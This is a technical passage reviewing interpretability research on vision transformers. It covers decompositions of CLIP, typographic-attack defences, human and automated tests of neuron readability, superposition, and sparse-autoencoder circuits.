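Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to models that have no text network, including DeiT, DINO, DINOv2 and Swin. Their software traces the computation backwards from the output and splits it into contributions wherever the operations are linear. It maps each contribution into CLIP's space with a learned linear map, so that CLIP's text network can be used to describe it.

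A map trained without constraints could stretch a minor feature until it looked like a head's main role. To prevent this, training pushes each map $f_i$ towards $f_i^{\top}f_i=I$, the condition under which it can rotate or reflect vectors but not change their lengths. The researchers prove that maps which preserve the order of vector lengths, both within and between components, must have this form up to a shared scale.

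The translation is still rough, which is a reason for caution about the label of any one head. For DeiT, the researchers could compare the descriptions with ones taken directly from the model's own class matrix. On average, only 18.5% of the top ten descriptions for a component matched exactly, though near-synonyms would count as misses. A single unrestricted map matched 8%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues got a more robust result, which doesn't depend on translation, by averaging out layers one after another, starting from the last. CLIP and DINOv2 lost all their accuracy after a few layers were averaged out, while models trained on ImageNet, such as DeiT and DINO, lost all of theirs only after more than half of their layers were. These models spread useful information over many components, and several heads often encode the same property. The researchers therefore score how strongly each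 component relates to each property instead of giving it one label.

Averaging out the ten components most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO. Like the original method, this one considers only direct contributions to the output.

### What direct contributions leave out

Replacing what CLIP's MLPs add directly to the final [CLS] token with its average barely changes accuracy. This doesn't show that CLIP hardly needs its MLPs, because an MLP can also write to a patch token, from which a later head carries the result to [CLS]. The decomposition then attributes the whole contribution to the head.

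Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured this route. If neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ has activation $p_i$ on token $i$ and writes the vector $w_n$, its second-order effect is

$$\phi_n=\sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_h\sum_i\big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{\ell',h}\big)\big(P\,W^{\ell',h}w_n\big).$$

The first bracket depends on the image and measures how much of the neuron's output each later head collects. The second is fixed after training and describes what that output becomes in CLIP's output space. For example, if the neuron has an activation of 5 on a patch that receives an attention weight of 0.2, it contributes 5 × 0.2 = 1 times the second bracket.

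In a 12-layer CLIP model, the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 had the largest effects. These layers sit just before or among the attention layers that contribute most directly. Vilas and colleagues found similar late MLP updates in classifiers. Each neuron's effect was significant in less than 2% of images.

Removing these second-order effects for all the neurons in layer 9 left ImageNet accuracy at 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages left it at 52.3%, even though that blocks every route by which the neurons affect the output. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers partly compensate for the missing input. The second-order calculation holds later layers fixed, so it measures what the neurons normally contribute, while replacing the activations measures how well the model performs without them.

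The second-order effect is also incomplete. It omits paths through later MLPs and treats attention weights as fixed, even though a neuron can change where later heads attend.

Even the direct split is much harder in CNNs. OpenAI also trained versions of CLIP with a ResNet as the image network, and ResNet blocks apply a non-linear function after each addition. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) could therefore divide up only the output of the last block. This was possible because CLIP replaces the ResNet's final averaging with an attention layer, which sums the outputs of its heads.

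The split works well within that last step. Bu and Gandelsman treated each combination of a neuron and a head as a separate path. Restricting every path to a single direction in CLIP's output space left accuracy unchanged at 70.7%, while restricting whole neurons to one direction lowered it to 66.9%. Using only a fixed 20% of the paths kept accuracy within about five points of the full figure. The paths are still polysemantic, and the method cannot trace them back into earlier convolutions.

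### Disabling the heads that respond to text

In a typographic attack, someone places a word in an image so that the model classifies the word instead of the object. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads in OpenCLIP that pass information about the word to the [CLS] token, and switched them off.

They first trained linear probes on [CLS] after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, a probe could identify the word with more than 99% accuracy. Attention layers generally raised the probes' accuracy and MLPs lowered it, so they limited their search to the attention heads.

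To rank the heads, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. They then switched off heads one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and kept each change if it improved accuracy on attacked images. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by one point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. A disabled head no longer writes to [CLS], but it continues to update the patch tokens.

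The last column of the table shows a simpler defence, which uses a separate detector to find text and blurs it before CLIP processes the image. All percentages are for a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| OpenCLIP model | Heads disabled | Ordinary images, before / after | Attacked images, before / after | Attacked images, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% / 75.0% | 46.9% / 66.8% | 68.5% |
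| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% / 79.5% | 51.9% / 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% / 83.4% | 54.1% / 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% / 82.6% | 46.7% / 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% / 84.7% | 61.9% / 78.6% | 80.8% |

The defence also worked on photographs of real handwritten notes, raising ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0% on the largest of three test sets. In a version of CLIP adapted to diagnose skin lesions, added text reduced accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling heads raised it back to 81.4%.

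Blurring protects every model better than Dyslexify does, so Dyslexify is more valuable as evidence about the mechanism than as a defence. But Dyslexify adds no computation when the model runs, whereas blurring requires searching every image for text.

The evidence that these heads carry text is strong. On a test of recognising printed words from a short list, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% after the change, while its accuracy on ordinary objects rose slightly. Gradually shifting the selected heads' attention from the patches to [CLS] itself also made attacks less effective, and shifting it the other way made them more effective.

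The highest-ranked head in ViT-B seems to use [CLS] as an attention sink when there is no text to attend to. Its total attention to the patches was higher on images with added text. It was also high on some supposedly text-free images, in which the researchers then found watermarks and copyright tags.

Unlike the averaging tests of Gandelsman and colleagues, this intervention changes [CLS] inside the running model, so later layers respond to the change and the results include indirect effects through [CLS]. It does not remove the text from the patch tokens, so a written word could still mislead models such as LLaVA, which use CLIP's patch tokens to answer questions about images.

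## How readable single neurons are

The Distill researchers started with single neurons, whereas the logit lens and the decomposition of CLIP describe tokens and heads. A ViT's closest equivalent to a CNN channel is an MLP neuron, which processes every token in the same way, so its activations form a map over the patches. Researchers can therefore test both architectures by checking whether people can tell what a neuron detects from the images that activate it.

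### Feature visualisation in a ViT

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, adapted feature visualisation, which the Distill researchers had used on InceptionV1. In a ViT, they maximise

$$\sum_p a_{\ell,i}(p),$$

the activation of entry $i$ in layer $\ell$, summed over all patches $p$. A penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Each step uses several altered copies of the image, which are shifted, recoloured and overlaid with noise.

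The method failed on keys, queries and values, where it produced fine-grained, meaningless patterns that looked much the same for early and deep layers. It worked on MLP neurons, and the researchers applied it to 38 models, including DeiT, ConViT and Swin. Neurons in early layers responded to edges and textures, and those in deeper layers to parts and then whole objects, as in CNNs. A later study of sparse-autoencoder features, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), also found edges, curves and low-frequency textures in ViTs.

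For one neuron in layer 5, the method produced an image resembling gravel. The photograph that activated this neuron most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the neuron was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. Activation maps stay local like this through most of the network, even though attention could spread the information anywhere. They are no longer local in the last layer, where a neuron that responds to shopping carts is active fairly evenly across the whole image, so its map doesn't show where the cart is.

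Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that visualisation fails on keys, queries and values because the model packs too much information into 768 numbers, while the MLP has four times as many. The MLP also differs in applying its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so rotating a head's queries and keys together changes nothing, and a single entry has no particular reason to match a feature. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) lists both too few dimensions and arbitrary axes as possible causes of polysemantic channels in CNNs. Comparing the MLP with the keys in a ViT can't separate the two explanations, because they differ in both respects.

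The pictures themselves are also open to some doubt. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, decided against using the method because the added noise is so strong that it amounts to a random search for activating images. When they reduced or removed the noise, the images became unintelligible again. This is a good reason to check each picture against real photographs, as Ghiasi and colleagues did. A newer method, *VITAL* (2025), produces images of whole classes for large ViTs, with some failures for both ViT-L/32 and ResNet-50.

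### Superposition

Olah and colleagues explain the car feature in InceptionV1's dog neurons by superposition. In a simple case, four neurons could represent six features if each feature activated a different pair. A later layer could recognise a feature by checking whether both neurons in its pair are active. Each neuron would respond to three unrelated features, so it would look polysemantic. But if two features that share no neurons were present together, all four neurons would be active, and the later layer would detect all six features.

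Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, turn this idea into a model of which features get a neuron of their own. They rank features by how much they help the network, and give the feature of rank $r$ an importance of $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. Its isolation $s_r$ compares how much of the best-matching neuron's variation comes from that feature with how much comes from others. A network with $N$ neurons then has to

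$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean neuron cleaner brings little benefit. At the optimum, an extra bit of isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any, so $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is constant. This gives

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1$$

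for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$.

If $\beta=2$ and the cutoff is 100, the tenth feature has an isolation of 99 and the fiftieth has 3, while every feature beyond the hundredth stays mixed with others. Quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the cutoff, so more features get clean neurons, but these neurons make up a smaller share of the network.

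The model assumes that larger networks also have more features to represent, so there are always features to mix. It includes neither convolution nor attention. Under this model, ViT neurons would be more polysemantic than CNN neurons only if ViTs learned more features per neuron.

### Testing people on nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel measured readability by testing whether people could predict what activates a unit (a CNN channel or a ViT neuron). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to choose the one that activated the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

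The researchers tested 84 randomly selected units in each network, with 30 people per unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their checks for attention and reliability. The nine networks were:

- five CNNs with ordinary ImageNet training: GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-B
- a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images
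- a ViT-B/32
- CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32

When the example images were real photographs, every network scored around 80%, including ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the researchers had decided in advance that only a gap of about 10 points would matter in practice. No network was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and both ViT and ConvNeXt were harder to read.

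ConvNeXt, a CNN of about the same size and generation as the ViT, also scored lower than GoogLeNet. Since ConvNeXt has no attention, this suggests that something else about modern networks is at least partly responsible for making their neurons harder to read.

Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did in every network where both were tested. The study has no scores for synthetic images in ViTs because of the doubts about Ghiasi and colleagues' method.

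A score of 80% also overstates how well people understand these units, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. They didn't run this harder version on a ViT, so they could have missed a difference between architectures in how neurons respond to ordinary images.

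### When chance is not 50%

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the game. A participant can win by working out what the unit does *not* respond to. If the nine least activating images all show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the other is probably the right answer.

To set a baseline, Colin and colleagues replaced the nine most activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. The ViT's original score is about 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet's is 23 points above, so they conclude that the ranking reverses in the ViT's favor.

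That conclusion depends on how one makes the correction. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, while the ViT could gain 46. Both networks achieved about 57% of their possible gain. The control experiment therefore removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is more readable, but it is weak evidence that the ViT is better. Colin and colleagues ran the control on only these two networks, so the scores of the other seven remain uncorrected.

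### An automated score for 835 models

Paying people to test every unit in hundreds of networks would cost more than a billion dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new photograph $q$ and a set of examples $E$. With $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the most and least activating examples, each photograph gets

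$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-),$$

and the probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big).$$

Here $q^+$ is the photograph that activates the unit more, $q^-$ is the other one, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a few of the human results. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the positive examples and 0.3 to the negative ones, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.45. The margins are 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for $q^+$ and 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.1 for $q^-$. The difference between them is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, so the program favours the right answer. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices.

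Across single units, the automated scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ones, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the method to predict which units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 would be easiest and hardest to interpret, and results from 236 new participants matched the predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units were about equally readable in every model, and most of the difference between models came from how many units were very hard to read. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.55.

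The nine networks in the human study, from most to least readable, were GoogLeNet, CLIP ResNet-50, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, the robust ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-B and CLIP ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 was more readable than ViT-B/32 both when the two were trained on ImageNet and when they were trained with CLIP. These comparisons hold the type of training roughly constant, so they are the best evidence here that ViT neurons are harder to read. But size may also explain the difference, because the ViTs are much larger than the ResNets, and ConvNeXt-B, a CNN closer to them in size, ranked between the two ViTs.

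The automated score also has the game's flaw, because it uses the least activating images in the same way. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored well above 0.5, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The network's score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the training data, then declined as accuracy rose. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suspect that networks first learn simple detectors, which people recognise easily, and later replace some of them with more complex ones. A low score could therefore mean that a neuron detects something abstract. Ghiasi and colleagues found CLIP neurons that respond to music or to death in many different kinds of scene, so the images that activate such a neuron may share a theme without looking alike.

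Wider layers within a model tended to have more readable units, as superposition would predict. Units in linear layers, the only units tested in ViTs, also scored slightly higher on average than units in convolutional layers. Narrow layers or an unfavourable choice of units are therefore unlikely to explain the ViTs' low ranking.

### Whether ViT neurons are more polysemantic

A neuron can be hard to read without being polysemantic, so a direct comparison needs a separate measure. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take the images that most activate a neuron, turn them into vectors with a model such as CLIP, and sort the vectors into two clusters. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the cluster averages, the neuron's polysemanticity is

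$$1-\cos(m_1,m_2).$$

A neuron gets a low value if its two clusters show different breeds of dog, and a high value if it responds to cat faces and car fronts.

Dreyer and colleagues report that ViTs usually scored lower on interpretability than larger, more accurate CNNs, as did smaller and weaker CNNs. This supports the claim that ViT neurons are more polysemantic, but the images were cropped differently for the two architectures. For CNNs, the researchers used a relevance method to crop each image to the part that activated the neuron. That method wasn't available for ViTs, so they enlarged the neuron's activation map and cropped with that. If the resulting crops were looser, the extra background could make a ViT neuron's images look less alike even if the neuron detects only one thing.

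Their finding that wider, more accurate models had more specialised neurons also conflicts with the 835-model survey, which found lower readability in more accurate models. Findings on depth conflict too. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found more polysemantic channels in later layers, but readability in the survey generally rose with depth, apart from drops near the start and end. Because these measures rank layers and models differently, a modest difference between ViTs and CNNs on one of them is weak evidence that either architecture has more readable neurons.

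Single neurons are hard to interpret partly because it is unclear what counts as one feature. *VisionLogic* (2025) found units with several meanings in both a ResNet and a ViT. One ResNet unit responded to fox ears and church tops, which are both triangular. A researcher could treat these as two features and call the unit polysemantic, or label it "triangular top" and call it monosemantic.

The existing data suggest that neurons in the tested ViTs are somewhat harder to read than those in older CNNs, but they don't establish that ViT neurons in general are more polysemantic than CNN neurons. Neurons in a modern CNN are also hard to read, and correcting for guessing removes the gap in the one pair of models where anyone has tried it. Training may matter more than architecture. When Colin and colleagues asked people to point out where sparse-autoencoder features were active, features from a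 supervised ViT-B scored 86 and those from a DINOv2 model of the same size scored 71 (chance is 50). A fair test of architecture would require training a ConvNeXt and a ViT of equal size on the same data with the same objective, then measuring both against a corrected baseline.

### Neurons that match across architectures

If ViTs and CNNs divided up the visual world in completely different ways, their neurons should rarely match. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for matches between supervised, DINO and CLIP versions of ResNet-50, two ViTs (trained with DINO and MAE), and several image generators. The method has three steps:

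1. Generate 1,600 images and record every unit's activation map for each one, resized to a common grid.
2. Compute the correlation between each unit in a generator and each unit in a recognition network, across all images and positions.
3. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.

Units that match the same generator unit form a group that spans several networks. Each set of images typically produced about 50 shared concepts. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, these concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, and the outlines of objects. The generator also helped to identify what a group detects. Images generated to activate one group showed that it responds to the colour red, although it had looked as if it might respond to hats.

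Fifty concepts is few for networks with thousands of units, though requiring all the networks to share a concept is strict. A match shows only that two neurons are active in the same places. A CNN might detect a dog's ear by combining edges at fixed offsets, while a ViT might do so by gathering information through attention, and the two neurons would still correlate.

Dravid and colleagues extended the method to vision transformers with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, comparing OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and another family with transformer-based image generators. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the proportion that are shared falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had hardly any matches and did not show this trend.

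In the 2026 study, GPT-5.4 then looked at each neuron's 20 most activating images in OpenCLIP and judged whether they showed a single feature. In larger models, more of the shared neurons passed this test and fewer of the others did, as the superposition model predicts. This could explain why average readability doesn't improve with scale, even though some neurons in large models are very clear. The clear ones are a shrinking minority, so a random sample of 84 units will mostly miss them. The study included only transformers, so it is unknown whether neurons in large modern CNNs split in the same way.

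## Sparse features and the circuits that link them

Gorton's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split some of InceptionV1's mixed neurons into cleaner features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applies the same idea throughout the depth of three ViTs (a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-B/16 and a base-sized DINOv2 with registers), then links the features into circuits. This work is the closest ViT equivalent to the Distill researchers' work on InceptionV1.

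### Rewriting a token as a few features

The paper uses the TopK sparse autoencoder, which fixes the number of active features instead of penalising the SAE for using many. For a token $x$ of 768 numbers, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b .$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat x$ is a constant $b$ plus $k$ directions multiplied by their scores.

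Suppose an SAE has a dictionary of five features and $k=2$, and a patch of a green apple gets the scores 5, 0.3, 4, −1 and 0.8. The SAE keeps the two highest scores, 5 for the first feature (say, green) and 4 for the third (a rounded edge), and approximates the token as $\hat x=b+5d_1+4d_3$. The error is $x-\hat x$.

Training minimizes the error. An extra loss term trains features that have stopped firing to reconstruct part of the error, so that they don't stay unused. The researchers trained a separate SAE for each layer on all the tokens from ImageNet images, including [CLS] and any registers. They accepted an SAE only if it explained more than 85% of the variance in the tokens.

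An SAE processes one token at a time, so each feature's activations can still be mapped over the image patches. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this to form hypotheses. A researcher selects a patch and is shown patches from other images that activate the same SAE features.

### What 6,600 features respond to

To compare features with neurons, the researchers drew 640 examples per layer at random from both. They rated each one as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not (0), without knowing whether it was a feature or a neuron. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same. Both groups rated the features clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

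The neurons may have been a weak baseline. The paper builds its circuits from the residual stream, so its "neurons" are presumably single entries of the token's vector, not MLP neurons. Single entries have no particular reason to represent anything, so MLP neurons would have been a harder test.

The researchers then labelled 200 features per layer, 6,600 in total, and checked one another's labels. That total implies 11 layers per model, one fewer than ViT-Base has. In the early layers, most features respond to simple properties such as colours and lines. Features that respond to objects and other high-level concepts become common in later layers. One feature in layer 5, for example, responds to the foreheads of many different animals. The progression is much the same in CLIP and DINOv2.

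Many early features seem meaningless from the images that activate them most alone, because they are often active on a single patch. They made sense once the researchers also displayed that patch.

Features in the middle layers got the lowest ratings. Some respond to the narrow space between two objects, others to vanishing points. The low ratings may therefore reflect how hard these features are to put into words as much as how mixed they are. The researchers could describe what some features respond to only by showing examples.

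Features can also change layers during training. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* tracked SAE features of the [CLS] token across layers and training epochs. Most moves happened early in training, and more were towards earlier layers than deeper ones. The deeper layers settled first.

### Curves, corners and positions

Three kinds of feature show what a ViT loses, or relearns, without a convolution's built-in equivariance.

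Curve detectors appear in layer 2 of the supervised ViT. The researchers drew artificial images with a curve in each patch, varied the angle and curvature, and recorded each feature's highest activation at each angle. Each detector responded to its own range of angles, and together they covered the full circle, as InceptionV1's curve detectors nearly do. A ViT can therefore learn curve detectors for different orientations without convolution.

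Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, found related evidence using striped patterns, a standard stimulus in neuroscience, at 36 orientations. They tested SAE features in ViTs from several families, including OpenCLIP, DeiT-III, DINOv2 and MAE. The features' tuning curves had half-widths of about 15° to 40°, similar to those of cells in the primary visual cortex. In most families, the tokens reflected orientation most strongly in the early to middle layers, but in MAE this was still increasing in the last layer. The training method made more difference than model size.

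Mohan and colleagues also followed the MLP neurons of an OpenCLIP model through training and found that the shallow layers settled first. The study of [CLS] features found the opposite, but the [CLS] token barely changes in the first half of a trained ViT, so there may have been few [CLS] features to settle in the early layers.

The second kind is a corner detector in layer 0. It responds to an L-shaped corner only when the corner fits the patch grid, and stays inactive if the grid splits the corner between patches. Moving the image by 16 pixels may therefore preserve the response, while moving it by 8 pixels can remove it. A convolutional filter that moves a pixel or two at a time would detect the corner in either place. Later layers of the ViT can still piece a split corner together, but they need attention to do it.

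The test of curve detectors can't show whether they have the same weakness, because every artificial curve lay inside a patch and the researchers kept only the highest activation over all patches. Drawing the curves across patch boundaries would show whether they do.

Position detectors, the third kind, respond to a place in the image whatever is there. To find them, the researchers measured how much a feature's activity reveals about the position of its patch. If a feature is active in a share $r_p$ of images at position $p$ and in a share $r$ over all $T$ positions, its score is

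$$I=\frac1T\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p\log\frac{r_p}{r}+(1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right].$$

A feature that is equally active everywhere scores zero. One that is always active in one row of a 14×14 grid and never elsewhere scores about 0.26 with natural logarithms. The cutoff was 0.05.

Position detectors in early layers pick out single rows, columns or patches, while those in deeper layers have more diffuse maps. Together, the detectors cover the whole image. They break translation equivariance completely, because moving an object doesn't move their response. A convolutional filter can break it only near the borders of an image. In a ViT, position is one more property of a token that other features can use, which fits the small set of row and column features that Mannes and colleagues found.

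### From features to a circuit

A list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the next. The residual replacement model treats each feature as a node in a graph and connects features in neighbouring layers. Each layer also has a node for the SAE's error. For a single image, the method works backwards:

1. Choose a quantity $m$ to explain, such as the score for "Granny Smith" minus the average score over all classes.
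2. In the last layer, keep the $k$ features with the most effect on $m$.
3. In the layer before, measure how much each feature affects $m$ through the features already kept, and keep the top $k$.
4. Repeat until the first layer.

The importance of the connection from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u'),$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose $u$ is 3 and its median is 1. If raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 0.5, and raising $d$ by 1 raises $m$ by 2, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. This estimates what would happen to $m$ if $u$ fell back to its median and affected the output only through $d$.

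Earlier methods for language models ranked a feature by its effect through all later features. Step 3 counts only its effect through those already in the circuit, so a grass feature irrelevant to recognising the apple is less likely to be added.

The method averages each feature's activation over all the tokens, which leaves one node per feature instead of one for each feature in each patch. This also makes the calculation about 200 times faster, since the gradients for all pairs of tokens can be summed together. A circuit takes a few seconds to compute.

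Gradients in ViTs are noisy, partly because of attention and layer normalisation. The researchers therefore adapted LibraGrad, which removes or rescales some of the backward gradient paths. After this correction, the contributions of the features and the model's constant terms add up exactly to the output, though the analysis leaves out the constant terms.

For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit with three features per layer is easy to follow. Features for green dominate layers 0 to 5. Detectors for round shapes appear by layer 6, and detectors for round fruit appear by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smith apples combines colour and shape, and it persists through the last layer.

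Setting $m$ to the activation of a single feature shows how the ViT builds that feature. For a layer 3 detector of upward-arching curves, the method found colour-contrast detectors in layer 0, line detectors in layer 1 and a simpler curve detector in layer 2. InceptionV1's curve circuits build up in much the same sequence.

In the apple circuit, the strongest connections between most pairs of layers joined features with nearly the same direction, so they probably reflect the residual stream carrying a feature forward rather than a computation. Between layers 3 and 4, however, two features in layer 3 had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 to one in layer 4, while their combination had a similarity of 0.62. This looks more like two features merging into a new one.

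### How faithful the circuits are

To test a circuit $C$, the researchers measured how much of $m$ remains when the model has only that circuit to work with:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $G$ is the full graph and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. If $m$ is 10 for the full graph, 2 for the empty circuit and 8 for the circuit being tested, faithfulness is 75%. The scores below come from 1,500 ImageNet images.

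| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, earlier selection method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features, backward selection | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, with corrected gradients as well | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons, with both improvements | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

Feature circuits do far better than neuron circuits in all three models. In CLIP, the best neuron circuits are hardly better than random ones, which score 25.0%. Correcting the gradients helps the feature circuits more than the new selection rule does.

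The 94.1% summarises circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so it doesn't mean that the three-feature apple circuit reproduces 94.1% of the model's score.

A circuit could produce good final scores even if its internal connections were wrong. To check for this, the researchers disabled the selected features in one layer and measured how far the selected features in later layers fell. The average drop was about 54%, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. They also reimplemented Rajaram and colleagues' method for CNNs. It did as well or slightly better on this test (55–57%), but its faithfulness was only 56.3%, 41.3% and 36.7%, so tracing strong connections from layer to layer doesn't guarantee that they lead to the class score.

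The best practical evidence for the circuits comes from disabling features that often accompany a class but don't define it. For example, freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the circuit for "freight car" includes a graffiti feature. The researchers picked one such feature by hand for each of seven classes already known to have misleading associations, and disabled it. Other examples were eucalyptus for "koala" and bird feeders for "hummingbird".

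They then tested how well the class score separates real examples from pictures that show only the misleading feature. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. Getting most of that improvement from one image per class is impressive, though a person still had to identify the misleading feature.

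### What averaging over tokens discards

The circuits are small enough to read because the method averages over tokens and skips the attention layers. Each choice discards information that is directly visible in InceptionV1's weights.

InceptionV1's car detector responds to windows above wheels. In a circuit averaged across image positions, "window" and "wheel" would each be a single node connected to "car", whatever their arrangement. Turning the car upside down could leave both averages the same. The circuit might still show an effect of orientation through position detectors, but it couldn't show which window was above which wheel.

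The curve circuit has the same gap. The ViT's circuit shows which line detectors contribute but not where they have to be active, whereas in InceptionV1 a 5×5 grid of weights shows where along the arc each piece of line has to be. The two networks build curves from similar features in a similar order, but that doesn't show they use the same mechanism. The ViT might not even need attention for a curve that fits inside one patch, because the MLP could recognise it from a single token.

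The gradients pass through attention, so the strength of each connection includes attention's effects. But the circuit doesn't show which head moved the information or which patch it came from. The researchers acknowledge that their method captures attention and MLPs only indirectly, and they leave the exchange of information between [CLS] and the patches to future work.

Keeping the positions makes the graph very large. With 50 active features per token, the 197 tokens and 12 layers of ViT-Base would give more than 118,000 nodes for one image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps a separate node for each layer and position in a model that processes images and text. It prunes the weak connections, and human experts then work out the final circuit from what is left.

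That work uses transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE reproduces a token, while a transcoder imitates an MLP, producing the MLP's output from its input through a few active features. This makes some connections very simple to calculate. As *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) explains, a transcoder adds its features' vectors to the residual stream, and later transcoders read from that stream with a linear map. If an earlier feature has activation $z_j$ and writes the vector $d_j$, and a later feature reads along $e_i$, the direct contribution is

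$$z_j\,(d_j\cdot e_i),$$

provided that the later feature is among those that TopK keeps. In this case TopK keeps 1,024 features, so the list for a single token is still long. Information that travels through an attention head also needs separate treatment.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested whether transcoders can stand in for the MLPs of CLIP. In their version, features from all layers up to layer $j$ help to reconstruct that layer's MLP output:

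$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j}z_i\,W^{i\to j} .$$

The table gives accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet after replacing the MLPs in all 12 layers.

| Model | Original | Replaced for [CLS] only | Replaced for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.4% | 80.9% | 68.9% |
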